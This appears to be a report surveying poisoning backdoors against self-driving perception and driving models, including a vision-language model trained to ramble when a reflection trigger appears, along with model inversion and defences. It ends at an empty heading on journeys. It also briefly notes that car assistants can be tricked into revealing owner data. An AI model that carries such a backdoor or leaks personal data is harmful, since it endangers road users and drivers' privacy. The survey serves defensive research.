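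Chaturvedi and colleagues poisoned lidar training scans to make detectors shrink the box around a car, and they defined success as the proportion by which the boxes shrank. With 15% of the scans poisoned, the attack scored 90% to 94% on three detectors, and precision on clean data stayed at about 90%. With 5% poisoned, it scored 70% on the one detector they tested at that level. When they instead aimed to make cars vanish, one of the detectors lost 95% of the boxes.

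They also recreated two earlier attacks with the same small panel, which scored only 34% to 50%. One was the 2022 attack, which had worked well with much bigger objects, so the comparison is weak evidence about the original. It suggests that a small trigger fails in the real world unless the attacker simulates the sensor carefully. Paper versions of the sign, without the special surface, still scored about 50% on a detector that combines camera and lidar, so a genuine sign on another driver's car might also set off the backdoor.

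### Labelling every pixel

In semantic segmentation, a model assigns a class to every pixel of an image, such as road, pavement, car or person. Earlier attacks on this task mostly made models label objects as background. In *Poisoning the Pixels*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) also made models label cars as people, empty road as cars and pavement as road. Mistaking pavement for road could lead a car to plan a route along the pavement, while phantom cars could make it brake unnecessarily.

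On the public driving dataset BDD100K, these attacks succeeded 91% to 98% of the time across three models. The researchers say the poisoned models performed comparably to unpoisoned models on clean images. That is fair for the best model, whose overlap score (a measure of how well predicted regions match the true ones) fell from 63.2% to no lower than 62.6%. But the score of another model, PSPNet, fell from 58.9% to 49.1% in the worst case. A developer with a clean version for comparison would probably have investigated a drop that large.

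The attack's success depended on what the dataset contained. When the aim was to make the model label objects as road, it worked on 94% of cars, 75% of people, 41% of motorcycles and 1% of trains. Zhang, Tian and colleagues attribute the failure on trains to how rarely they appear in the data.

They also planted a fault that affected only red cars carrying the trigger. A tester who had guessed the trigger but tried it on a blue car would have found nothing wrong.

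### Other cars' movements as triggers

An attacker may be able to trigger a backdoor by driving a certain way, without using an object. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) poisoned an end-to-end driving model trained by offline reinforcement learning, meaning that it learned from a fixed collection of recorded drives and their rewards without trying out actions itself. They changed the recorded actions and rewards in 10% of the data. When two other cars moved in a chosen pattern, such as both passing the victim car at the same moment, the victim swerved left or braked hard.

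At first the backdoor was so sensitive that the model also failed in 78% to 100% of drives where a manoeuvre merely resembled the trigger, such as a single car passing. Chen and colleagues then added an equal number of decoys, which were recordings of similar manoeuvres followed by normal driving. This reduced failures after lookalike manoeuvres to between 0% and 13%, but roughly doubled the amount of data the attacker had to supply.

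In a driving simulator, the main version of the poisoned model failed to reach its destination in 56% to 100% of drives when the trigger appeared, depending on the manoeuvre and route difficulty. Without the trigger, it failed in 0% to 34% of drives, compared with 0% to 23% for a clean model.

Chen and colleagues report that the attack also worked with two other training algorithms, but their figures are mixed. On the hardest routes, a poisoned model trained simply to imitate the recorded driving failed 31% of the time with the trigger and 35% without it, so the backdoor had no visible effect. With the third algorithm, the clean model never failed on those routes, but the poisoned one failed 37% of the time even without the trigger, so ordinary test drives would have exposed it.

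The simulator also gave the model a clean summary of its surroundings instead of camera images or raw lidar scans. A real car would have to track both other vehicles accurately to recognise the trigger.

### Slowing a model down

A vision-language model answers written questions about images, and some experimental driving systems use one to help interpret a scene. In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two such models to ramble whenever a faint reflection appeared in the front camera's image, so that even a correct answer could arrive too late to be useful. In the poisoned examples, they put a funny story or a fake update notice before the correct answer.

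This attack was much less reliable than the others. With 10% of the training images poisoned, the models produced the unwanted text on 0% to 46% of the images with a reflection, depending on what was reflected and which text the attackers had used. In further tests on one of the models, the rate was below 3% with 5% of the data poisoned and 61% to 71% with 20%. Those figures may contain a copying error, because the paper lists identical results for the two kinds of text at every poisoning rate except 10%.

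Liu and colleagues measured the delay in words. In one case the average answer grew from 177 words to 229. If a model produced 50 words a second, the extra 52 would take about a second, and a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 14 metres in that time. The delay matters only if the car waits for the answer, so a time limit in the surrounding software would remove most of the danger.

### The backdoor results compared

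The percentages in the fifth column measure different things, so they do not rank the attacks.

| Study | Task | What the attacker could change or knew | Share poisoned | Result with trigger | Result without trigger | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Lane detection | Images and labels | 0.6–2.8% | Direction wrong by 18.5–25.7° | Almost unchanged | Recorded images, two vehicles |
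| Liao and colleagues | Lane detection | Images and labels; knew the model | 10% | 67–95%; 57% outdoors | Accuracy down by up to 3.1 points | Recorded images, photographs of real triggers |
| Zhang, Zhu and colleagues | Lidar detection | Their own scans and labels; knew the model's design | 14% | 92%; 89–97% outdoors | Up to 7 points fewer cars found | Recorded scans, real car (detection only) |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues | Lidar detection | Scans and labels in a public dataset | 15% | 90–94% | Precision about 90% | Real scans |
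| Zhang, Tian and colleagues | Segmentation | Images and labels | A small share | 91–98% | Overlap score down by 0.1–9.8 points | Recorded images |
| Chen and colleagues | End-to-end driving | Recorded actions and rewards | 10%, plus decoys | 56–100% of drives failed | 0–34% of drives failed | Simulator |
| Liu and colleagues | Questions about images | Images and answers | 10% | 0–46% | Slightly poorer answers | Recorded images |

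### Could a real attacker get this much access?

Research datasets are so small that 10% of TuSimple is only about 360 images, and 15% of the lidar training set that Chaturvedi and colleagues used is about 560 scans. For a company that trained on ten million clips, 10% would be a million, which no single labeller could alter. But an attacker might need far fewer if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, as Souly and colleagues found for language models.

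The driving experiments do not settle how the number of poisoned images affects an attack's success. Liao and colleagues poisoned 10% of each of their two datasets, but the attack worked less well with about 8,800 poisoned images in CULane than with 360 in TuSimple. The difficulty of the scenes seems to have mattered more than the number of poisoned images. When Chen and colleagues raised the poisoning rate from 10% to as much as 40%, the backdoor became more reliable, but the model drove worse without the trigger, which made the poisoning easier to detect.

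The kind of access matters as much as the amount. Han and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both assume the attacker is a dishonest company that labels data for carmakers. Labelling companies are common in the industry, and Chen and colleagues note that the makers of two well-known driving datasets credit an outside firm, Scale AI, with the labels. But a labelling company is normally asked only for labels, while most of these attacks also alter the images or scans. The attack on the end-to-end model goes further, because it rewrites the record of how the car steered and the rewards for that steering. A carmaker would normally get the steering record from the car itself and calculate the rewards with its own software.

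A labeller could avoid editing images by staging the trigger in the real world. An accomplice would set out the cones where a carmaker's fleet would film them, and the labeller would mark the lanes wrongly in those clips. The plan would still depend on the clips being selected for training and assigned to that labeller.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues instead assume that car owners contribute scans and draw the boxes themselves. In a programme like BMW's, customers supply recordings but not labels, so an owner acting alone could not carry out this attack. Chaturvedi and colleagues assume that the attacker publishes a doctored version of a public dataset. Checking a copy against the original publisher's hashes would reveal changes made after release.

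Keeping the model's design secret would probably not do much to prevent poisoning. Liao and colleagues used their knowledge of the detector to find the most effective spot for the mud, but when they placed it at random, the average success rate fell by only 3 to 7 percentage points. Zhang, Tian and colleagues designed their triggers on a stand-in model, and they made similar choices when they used stand-ins of different designs.

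### Does adding more data dilute the poison?

Developers often enlarge a dataset with altered or synthetic examples, a practice called data augmentation. Because this dilutes or blurs the poison, some researchers have suggested that it also cleans the data. Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2026) tested this on point clouds in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks* and found the opposite.

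Researchers trained a classifier to tell two kinds of object apart, using 1,500 examples of each. To poison the data for one kind, they deleted half the points from some of its examples, chosen at random, and left the labels correct. In one version, the classifier trained on these examples directly. In the other, a generative adversarial network, a program that learns to produce imitations of its training data, first learned from the poisoned examples, and the classifier then trained on the imitations.

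| Poisoning rate | Extra misses, trained directly | Extra misses, trained on synthetic copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 12% |
| 40% | 5.8% | 17.6% |

The percentages understate the damage because Lazrag and colleagues divided the extra misses by all 600 test objects, though only 300 were of the poisoned kind. At the highest poisoning rate, the attack caused the classifier trained on synthetic copies to miss about an additional 35% of those 300 objects, compared with about 12% for the one trained directly. This makes sense, since a generator that learns from damaged examples will reproduce the damage.

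However, the experiment did not closely resemble an attack on a real car. The objects came from ModelNet, a library of computer-designed shapes, rather than from lidar scans of traffic. Synthetic examples replaced the real ones in the poisoned class, whereas a developer would usually mix the two. The attack also had no trigger, so it simply made the classifier less accurate, which an ordinary test would reveal. Lazrag and colleagues estimated that, at 40% poisoning, the chance of the fault affecting a vehicle's decisions rose from 4% to 13% with synthetic data. They set some of the estimate's inputs by hand, so it does not measure how any vehicle drove.

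Augmentation can weaken a backdoor if the added examples contradict it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues matched the poisoned scans with an equal number of correctly labelled scans of cars with assorted objects on their roofs, which trained the detector to recognise such cars. The attack's success rate fell from 94% to 77%, and to 72% when all the added objects had roughly the same shape as the trigger. A developer who did not know the trigger would have to guess which objects to add, and the attack still worked most of the time even with objects shaped like the trigger.

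### Would the rest of the car prevent a crash?

Most of these success rates apply to single images or scans, but a car receives many each second, and its tracking software can keep track of an object through a few missed detections. If the software drops another vehicle only after missing it in ten scans in a row, and each scan is independent, an attack that works on 60% of scans would succeed in about 0.6% of ten-scan stretches (0.6¹⁰), while one that works on 95% would succeed in about 60%. In practice, scans taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same, so an attack that works on one will probably work on the next. The weaker attack would therefore be more dangerous than this calculation suggests.

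**Sensor fusion.** Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proposed combining lidar with cameras or radar as a defence, and Chaturvedi and colleagues later attacked a detector that combines lidar with a camera. They altered only the lidar data in each poisoned example. The attack made the detector miss the car 58% of the time, compared with 95% for a detector that used lidar alone. The camera evidently helped against this version of the attack, but not against the other, which succeeded in shrinking the box 96% of the time.

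That detector merges both sensors' data inside one network, which can learn from the false labels to ignore the camera. Using a separate detector for each sensor should be harder to fool, because the camera's detector would have no trigger to learn from. An attacker might respond with a trigger that both sensors can detect, such as the coloured sticker that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest adding to the roof object.

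When a separate planner uses the detected lanes, an assistance system can notice if every lane vanishes at once and hand control back to the driver. It is harder to detect when all the lanes shift sideways together, because the result still looks like a road and the planner would need a map or the paths of other cars to find the error. In the experiments by Liao and colleagues, attacks that made lanes vanish usually had the highest success rate, so the most reliable attack may also have been the easiest for a car to handle safely.

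The ground vehicle that hit the trees ran off-the-shelf driving software, and any checks it made did not prevent the collision. The model that Chen and colleagues attacked controlled the steering and throttle directly, with no separate planner to override it.

An emergency brake that relies on radar could stop a car from hitting a vehicle that its lidar detector had missed. It would offer less protection if it used the poisoned detector's results or a model trained on the same labels. It might also react too late to a sudden swerve off the road, and it could not undo a sudden stop, one of the two behaviours Chen and colleagues planted. None of these experiments measured how often emergency braking would have prevented a collision, so their success rates can't be reliably converted into crash rates.

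### Experiments and real incidents

In every experiment in this section, the researchers poisoned their own copy of a dataset and trained their own model on it. None attacked the model in a production car or documented a case in which someone else did. The experiments are evidence that poisoning can work, but they don't show how often anyone has tried it.

Real cases of poisoning could be hard to recognise, because only the carmaker or its supplier would have the training data needed to tell a backdoor from an ordinary mistake. Carmakers generally don't publish their training sets, so outsiders can't search them for poison the way Carlini and colleagues searched public web datasets.

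## How does model inversion recover training data?

Each training example changes a model's weights slightly, in a way that depends on the example. This is why a few poisoned examples can introduce a fault, and why an attacker can sometimes use the weights or the model's outputs to reconstruct what the examples looked like. The attacker rarely gets an exact copy of a training image. More often, the result resembles something in the training data or is a convincing picture of something that was never in the data.

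### Traces of examples in the weights

The simplest image classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, with a separate set of weights for each class. After each training image x, a common training method changes the weights for class k as follows:

w_k ← w_k + η × (t_k − p_k) × x

Here p_k is the probability the model currently gives to class k, t_k is 1 if the image belongs to that class and 0 if it does not, and η is a small step size. Each step adds or subtracts a faint copy of the image. If the weights start at zero, the trained weights are a weighted sum of training images. In a face-recognition system where class k is one person, displaying w_k as a picture may show a faint image of that person's face.

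Deep networks mix their training examples in more complicated ways. *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review with its own experiments, describes a proof that the weights of certain two-class networks are still a weighted sum, this time of the network's derivatives at the training examples. An attacker can therefore, in principle, solve for the examples. When the reviewers tried this on a larger network trained on faces, the results had almost nothing in common with the originals.

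A standard definition measures how far a model depends on one example i in a training set D:

memorisation of i = P(correct on i, trained on D) − P(correct on i, trained on D without i)

A score of 0 means the model would have recognised the image anyway, from patterns in other images. A score of 1 means it succeeds only because it trained on that image. Wen and colleagues measured an average score of 1.00 for a VGG16 network trained on 1,000 images from the celebrity-face dataset CelebA, and 0.30 with 20,000 images. Rare cases are more exposed than common ones because models tend to memorise rare or unique classes, as Oualha (2025) points out in *SoK: Privacy-Enhancing Technologies in Artificial Intelligence*.

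*Privacy Preserving Properties of Vision Classifiers* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025) reports that a model is more confident about its training images than about invented ones, and that small changes to the training images affect its answers less. Training images also produce smaller gradients, because training has already fitted the weights to them. An attacker who has the weights can use these differences to steer a search towards images like the real ones.

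### From a drug dose to a face

The first attack called model inversion recovered a gene variant. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, studied a model that predicts a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from age, medical history and genes. The attacker knew a patient's actual dose y and background but not the genotype. In the simplest case, where only the genotype is missing, the attack tries each variant v and picks the one that maximises

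P(dose is y, given that the model predicts f(v, background)) × P(v)

where P(v) is how common the variant is. The attack needs only black-box access to the model, plus the patient's details and some population statistics. It found the right variant of one gene up to 58% of the time, against 36% for guessing from population frequencies.

Most of that gain came from a general link between genes and dose, rather than from the model memorising patients. The attack was only about 4% more accurate for people in the training set than for others.

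Trying every possible value is hopeless for an image with thousands of pixels. In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, instead reversed the training procedure, keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the image until the model was confident that it showed a chosen person. In the notation used for training, attacks of this kind

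minimise over x: L(f(x; w), y) + λR(x)

where y is the person's name or label, R is a penalty for implausible images and λ sets its strength. The 2015 face attack left R out. Later versions penalised abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels, for example. The attacker needs the label and white-box access, because the weights show which way to change each pixel.

The researchers tested this on models that recognised 40 people from seven training photographs each. Recovering a face from the simplest model took 1.4 seconds. Online workers then tried to find the person among five photographs. When the person was there, a majority of workers picked the right photograph for up to 87% of the faces, though choosing among five photographs is much easier than identifying a stranger. Two deeper networks produced blurrier faces, as one would expect if their weights are further from being a sum of images.

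A black-box attacker can estimate the same gradient by changing one pixel at a time and measuring how the model's confidence changes. For the simplest model, this took about a minute, and the recovered faces looked identical to those from the white-box attack. For the deeper networks, each step required about 20,600 queries, or 24 minutes at 70 milliseconds per query, and a full attack would have taken 50 to 80 days.

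### Searching only among realistic images

With a deep network, the plain search often produces something like static. Wen and colleagues show images resembling random noise that a separate classifier assigned to the intended class with over 90% confidence. Training shapes a network's outputs on realistic images, which are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel arrangements, and leaves its outputs on the rest largely arbitrary.

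In 2020, *The Secret Revealer* introduced a way to stay within that fraction. The attacker first trains a generator G on public images, such as photographs of other people's faces. The generator turns a short list of numbers z into a realistic face, and the attacker searches for the list instead of the pixels:

minimise over z: L(f(G(z); w), y) + λR(z)

The reconstruction is the generator's output, G(z), and R(z) keeps z within the range where the generator works well. The search covers a few hundred numbers rather than tens of thousands of pixels. The attacker needs white-box access and similar images, but none from the private training set.

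A generator produces a convincing face however much the model has retained about the person, so the picture may owe more to the public photographs than to the private ones. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained the generators on a different set of faces, and the attacks became only moderately worse. They also put a black square in the corner of some training images, as in a backdoor attack, and tried to reconstruct the data from the trained model. DeepInversion, an attack that uses no outside images, clearly reproduced the square, which can only have come from the model. This suggests that inversion could also help a developer discover an unknown trigger.

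### Data hidden in a training update

Gradient inversion targets the updates that cars send in federated learning. In the simplest case an update is the gradient g, which lists how the error on the car's data would change with each weight. The attacker starts with a made-up image x′ and label y′, calculates the gradient they would produce, and adjusts both to

minimise over x′ and y′: ‖∇L(f(x′; w), y′) − g‖²

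where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. This requires the update and the weights that the car was using when it calculated it. The server has both, and so might someone who intercepts the traffic.

In a very small model, the attacker can calculate the input x from the gradient without searching. If the score is w·x + b and c is the rate at which the error changes with the score, the gradient is c × x for the weights and c for b, so dividing the first by the second gives x. For example, if a two-pixel image is (0.2, 0.8) and c is −0.5, the car sends (−0.1, −0.4) and −0.5, and the attacker divides to recover the exact image.

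If the car averages its update over that image and another one, (0.6, 0.4), for which c is −0.3, it sends (−0.14, −0.26) and −0.4. Dividing the first by the second gives (0.35, 0.65), a blend of the two images. Larger networks produce many more numbers per update, which can help an attacker separate the images, but averaging over more images still makes that harder.

Researchers have since extended the attack to large batches of images and to leaks that build up over several rounds of training, according to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026). *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) warns of a gap between demonstrations under controlled conditions and the risk in realistic deployments. It also cites the Swedish privacy regulator IMY, which found such attacks difficult but considered them capable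 of exposing another participant's private information. In the tests by Wen and colleagues, the original gradient attack scored 0.03 to 0.04 on face images, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

### Copy, likeness or invention

An attack can return a particular training record, which is the aim of gradient inversion. It can also return a typical member of a class, with the features the model associates with that label, or a plausible invention that the model accepts although it resembles nobody in the training data. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, call the first result reconstruction and the second recovery, but many papers use the words interchangeably.

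How much a typical member of a class reveals depends on the class. It is a portrait of a specific person when the class is one named person, but a typical "pedestrian" doesn't depict anyone in particular.

The attacker has no original to compare the result with, but researchers do. Wen and colleagues scored ten attacks on two levels. Their dataset-level measure, called FID, compares the overall statistics of the reconstructions with those of the training set, and a lower score is better. At the level of single images, they matched each reconstruction with the most similar training image and averaged the similarities. They also calculated

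coverage = training images that are the closest match to some reconstruction ÷ all training images

so that an attack could not score well by producing the same good likeness again and again. None of the ten attacks recovered a dataset exactly. One of the best, PLGMI, reached a similarity of only 0.16 and a coverage of 19% on a model trained on 20,000 CelebA images.

The same experiments show that realism can be misleading, because with more training data the reconstructed faces became more realistic but less like the people they were supposed to show. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images, PLGMI's FID improved from 128 to 85. But when Wen and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of six reconstructions, one for each size of training set, looked most like the original, it chose the one from the smallest set for 325 of 1,000 faces and the one from the largest for 68.

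Most studies of face inversion use another test, counting a reconstruction as a success if a second classifier, trained on the same people, identifies it as the target. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, rechecked 27 sets of results by showing the reconstructions to Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose AI model, alongside real photographs of the target. Several attacks had success rates above 90% when judged with the second classifier, but none reached 80% when judged with Gemini. In the most extreme case, where the attackers had trained their generator on faces from works of art, the rate fell from 72.5% with the classifier to 1.6% with Gemini.

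This happens because the search looks for any pattern the target model responds to, including patterns that mean nothing to a person, and a similar classifier often responds to the same ones. In one comparison, the second classifier accepted 89% of the reconstructions that did not resemble the target, but under 1% of randomly chosen photographs of other people. Gemini also makes errors, recognising 94% of true matches and wrongly accepting 4% of false ones, but these errors are far too small to account for the gap.

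### Membership, attributes and stolen models

In membership inference, the attacker must already have a record and learns only whether the model was trained on it. Even this can be sensitive, for example if everyone in the dataset has the same illness. One method is to train many models with the record and many without it, then see which group the target model behaves like. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) reports attacks that succeeded against models trained on Amazon's and Google's platforms, without knowledge of the algorithms those platforms used. It links the attacks' success to overfitting, a model's tendency to fit its training examples better than new ones.

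Attribute inference fills in a missing detail about a person when the attacker already knows the rest. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) uses the gene attack, the original "model inversion", as its example, so that attack is now often called attribute inference.

In model extraction, an attacker copies a model by sending it many inputs and training an imitation on its answers. This does not expose private data directly, but Wang and Luan note in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) that a successful copy can make inversion possible. An attacker with only black-box access to the original model can run a white-box attack on the copy.

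### How close do black-box attacks come?

Wen and colleagues compared model inversion attacks on a copy of a model with attacks on the real weights. The stronger attacks worked less well on the copy, and the gap was wider for more complex images. Some weak attacks did no better with the real weights, apparently because they made little use of them.

The table gives recent results. The first black-box attack receives confidence scores, and the second only the name of the predicted class.

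| Study | Model and data | Access | Success rate | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | ResNet-152, FaceScrub faces | White-box | 82%; 97% with an adapted attack | Second classifier |
| Smith and colleagues | ResNet-152, CelebA faces | White-box | 46%; 70% with an adapted attack | Second classifier |
| Ho and colleagues | ResNet-18, FaceScrub faces | White-box | 91% | Second classifier |
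| Ho and colleagues | The same reconstructions | White-box | 28% | Gemini 2.0 |
| Liu and Zhu | ResNet-50, palm prints | Black-box, confidence scores | 54% | Target model and second classifier |
| Liu and Zhu | Iris scans, model with reduced precision | Black-box, labels only | 63% | Target model and second classifier |

The rows use different data, so the 63% with labels alone can't be compared with the 46% with the weights. Some black-box attacks have beaten white-box ones in direct comparisons, but *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) notes that those comparisons used older white-box attacks on low-resolution images, and predicts that newer white-box attacks will do better at high resolution. The evidence best supports the view that black-box attacks perform nearly as well as white-box attacks on simple models and small images.

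*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) reports the improved white-box figures, which came from replacing a standard attack's error function and making its steps ten times larger. These results seem to contradict Ho and colleagues, who found that reported success rates were too high, but both can be right. Researchers may test attacks weaker than the strongest one and also use a judge that counts too many attempts as successes.

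Smith and colleagues examined the choice of judge by rescoring the standard attack's images with a classifier trained to rely on visible features. The success rate fell from 82% to 46% for an ordinary model, but rose from 43% to 90% for a model trained to resist evasion attacks. A success rate therefore means little unless the researchers also say who or what judged the images.

### Coarser answers and less memorisation

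The easiest defence is to reveal less information with each prediction. In the 2015 face experiments by Fredrikson and colleagues, the black-box attack produced an unrecognisable image when confidence scores were rounded to the nearest 0.05, and no image when they were rounded to the nearest 0.1. But rounding only blocks attacks that need precise scores. *Robust Privacy* (2026) describes an attack that needs no confidence scores. The attacker makes small changes to an image, observes which ones switch the predicted label, and moves away from those changes towards images whose label is harder to switch.

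More elaborate changes to the output give some protection but reduce accuracy. When Liu and Zhu altered the probabilities that their iris model returned, the label-only attack's success rate fell from 63% to 37%, and the model's accuracy fell from 92.8% to 87.6%. Changing the output does not stop an attacker who has the weights, because they can compute the original probabilities.

Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely so that it fits on a small computer, has mixed effects. On palm prints, a 4-bit version designed for privacy cut the success of a black-box attack from 54% to 26%, while accuracy fell from 99.0% to 96.6%. One white-box attack failed on 8-bit models because rounding had removed the gradient it needed. Liu and Zhu treat this only as an obstacle to one kind of search, since the information may still be in the model.

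Reducing overfitting should help because a model that relies on general patterns is less likely to store individual images. More training data reduces overfitting, as seen in the falling memorisation scores. Developers can also change the training method. Smith and colleagues tested several such changes on the same network and faces, first with the standard attack and then with their adapted attacks.

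| Training method | Accuracy on new images | Standard attack succeeds | Strongest attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| MixUp (trains on blends of two images) | 97.1% | 48.8% | 90.6% |
| Trap-MID (plants decoys for the attacker) | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| NegLS (changes how labels count in training) | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| TL-DMI (adapts a pre-trained model) | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% |
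| AT-AT (makes the model easier to fool) | 94.1% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

The NegLS defence appeared excellent against one attack but did worse against another. TL-DMI was more robust, but it reduced the model's accuracy by five percentage points, and nearly half the attacks still succeeded. On CelebA, RoLSS kept the attack success rate to 7%, largely because it made the model much less accurate, at 53.7% compared with 84.5% without the defence.

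AT-AT withstood every attack, but Smith and colleagues present it as an experiment, not a practical defence. It makes the model rely on patterns that people can't see, so the attacker recovers nothing recognisable. However, tiny changes to an image can then mislead the model, so a developer who used AT-AT to protect faces would make evasion attacks easier. Across the methods they tested, models that were harder to fool generally leaked more about their training data, and they leave open whether any practical defence can avoid this trade-off.

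### Secure aggregation

In federated learning, secure aggregation hides each car's update from the server. The cars agree on random numbers that cancel in the total, and each car adds its own to its update before sending it. Suppose one car's update is 3 and another's is 5. The first adds 100 and sends 103, and the second subtracts 100 and sends −95. The server adds these to get the correct total, 8, but cannot work out either update from what it receives.

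An attacker at the server then has to invert the sum, which mixes many cars' images as the two-pixel example mixed two. Protection is weak if very few cars take part, or if the server controls most of them and can subtract their updates from the sum. The method also does not limit what the finished model reveals, and it makes poisoning harder to defend against. Because the server receives only the total, it cannot take the median of the cars' updates or limit the size of a suspicious one unless the developers add further cryptography.

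### Differential privacy

The defences above make particular attacks harder. Differential privacy instead limits what any attack could learn about one record. Let A be a training algorithm that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. The algorithm is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

P(A(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) is in S)

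A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. At ε = 0, the record would have no effect, and the model could learn nothing from anyone's data.

At ε = 1 the factor is e, about 2.72. If some outcome of training has a 10% chance without a person's record, it has a chance of between 3.7% and 27% with it. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that the record was in the training data can become at most 73% sure (2.72 ÷ 3.72) after studying the model. An attacker who starts at 1% can reach at most 2.7%. At ε = 5 the factor is 148, and an attacker who starts at 50% could become 99.3% sure, so the guarantee is very weak.

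These limits apply to one record. If a person appears in ten records, the factor becomes e^(10ε), which is about 22,000 at ε = 1. A developer who wants to protect people must therefore treat everything recorded about one person as a single record. This is difficult with video when the people in it have not been identified.

To train a deep network with differential privacy, developers usually limit the size of each example's gradient and add random noise to the sum of the gradients before updating the weights. The privacy guarantee normally adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the definition, which allows a slight chance of exceeding the limit on privacy loss.

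The noise reduces accuracy, which matters a great deal in some uses. In the warfarin study, Fredrikson and colleagues found that an ε of 1 or less stopped the attack from predicting genotypes accurately. In their simulated clinical trials, however, protected models with an ε of 5 or less raised the risk of death and other serious harm to as much as 1.26 times the risk under ordinary fixed dosing, which uses no model.

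That result came from early algorithms and a training set of only 2,644 patients. As a dataset grows, the noise needed to hide one record stays about the same while the combined signal from the other records gets stronger, so a company with millions of recordings could expect to lose less accuracy. The model would lose accuracy mainly on rare events, because a strict ε prevents it from learning much about a hazard that appears in only one recording.

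## What could model inversion reveal from a vehicle's models?

Most of a car's models would reveal little personal information to an attacker. Inverting a pedestrian detector would probably produce a vague human figure, but inverting a model that recognises the car's owner could produce the owner's face. Researchers have tested only a few of the possible attacks on data like a vehicle's, and their clearest success so far involved locations rather than images.

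### One person per class

Inverting a finished model usually recovers what the examples in a class have in common. *Privacy-preserving Machine Learning through Data Obfuscation* (2018) describes the attacker's goal as the average of the class:

average = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) ÷ n

where x₁ to xₙ are the training images that share a label. Suppose a car learns to recognise a driver called Anna from 20 photographs. All 20 show Anna, so their average is a blurred portrait of her. If a detector's "pedestrian" class contains a million people, each contributes a millionth of the average, and nobody is recognisable in it. Deep networks don't store a literal average, but the same reasoning applies to the features they learn.

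*An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) objects to calling this a leak of training data, because the recovered features describe the class in general unless the training examples make up the whole class. The objection holds for pedestrians but gives Anna little protection, since anything true of her class is true of her. An attacker could recover a good likeness of her that matches none of the 20 photographs. The attacker can also use her label to target her, while a pedestrian detector has no label for an individual passer-by.

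Training a model to generalise better doesn't prevent model inversion. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) found that a standard inversion attack worked well once the model generalised well enough. A model can't recognise new photographs of a person without learning what that person looks like. A pedestrian detector, by contrast, improves by ignoring the differences between pedestrians.

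### Faces, gaze and voices

There appears to be no published inversion attack on a car's own face recogniser, so the evidence comes from face recognition in general. Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023), in *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, reported the first success rate above 90% on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. Ho and colleagues showed that rates this high can badly overstate how much the reconstructed images resemble the person.

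The risk also depends on how the recogniser works. Some systems use a network trained on other people's faces to turn the driver's face into a list of numbers, then compare it with a list stored in the car. The network has no class for the driver and was never trained on the driver's photographs, so an attacker would have to target the stored list instead.

Driver-monitoring models normally sort images by what the driver is doing. In *SecureDrive-FL*, Gül, Tunuguntla and colleagues (2026) trained one on more than 50,000 images in ten classes, such as texting with the right hand, drinking and reaching behind. Inverting the "drinking" class should produce an image of a generic person with a cup. A gaze model outputs directions, so inverting one of those directions should produce an image of a generic pair of eyes looking that way. No vehicle experiment seems to have tested either prediction.

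Federated learning changes this, because an update from one car describes the few people who drive it. In the simulation by Gül and colleagues, each of the six participants held images of only three to five drivers. The researchers list reconstruction from updates as a threat, and guard against it by adding noise during training and encrypting the largest parts of each update. But their main test of interception measured the model's accuracy, which was 78.2% with encryption and 10.4% without it, about the same as guessing. This shows whether training survived an attacker who tampered with the updates, but not how much of a driver's face an eavesdropper could have rebuilt.

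The formal privacy guarantee in that system is also weak. The noise gives an ε of 4 for one round, but the privacy loss accumulates over rounds, and Gül and colleagues calculate a total of about 48.9 after 120. The factor e^ε is then roughly 2 × 10²¹, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. The noise might still obstruct a practical attack, but the only way to find out is to attempt a reconstruction.

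How much inversion could reveal about a person's voice also depends on the model's classes. A model that tells the household's speakers apart has a class for each person, so inverting it might produce something resembling one person's voice. A speech recogniser links sounds to words that many people say, so inverting it should reveal much less about any one speaker. None of the vehicle experiments in this section involved a voice model.

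An assistant built on a language model has a different weakness, in that it can repeat text it memorised in training. It may also have access to personal information that was never in its training data, such as the owner's last destination. Persuading the assistant to read that out is not model inversion. *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot* (gHale, 2026) reports a warning from Srijita Basu, a software engineering researcher at Gothenburg, that people can trick car assistants into revealing information.

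### Journeys

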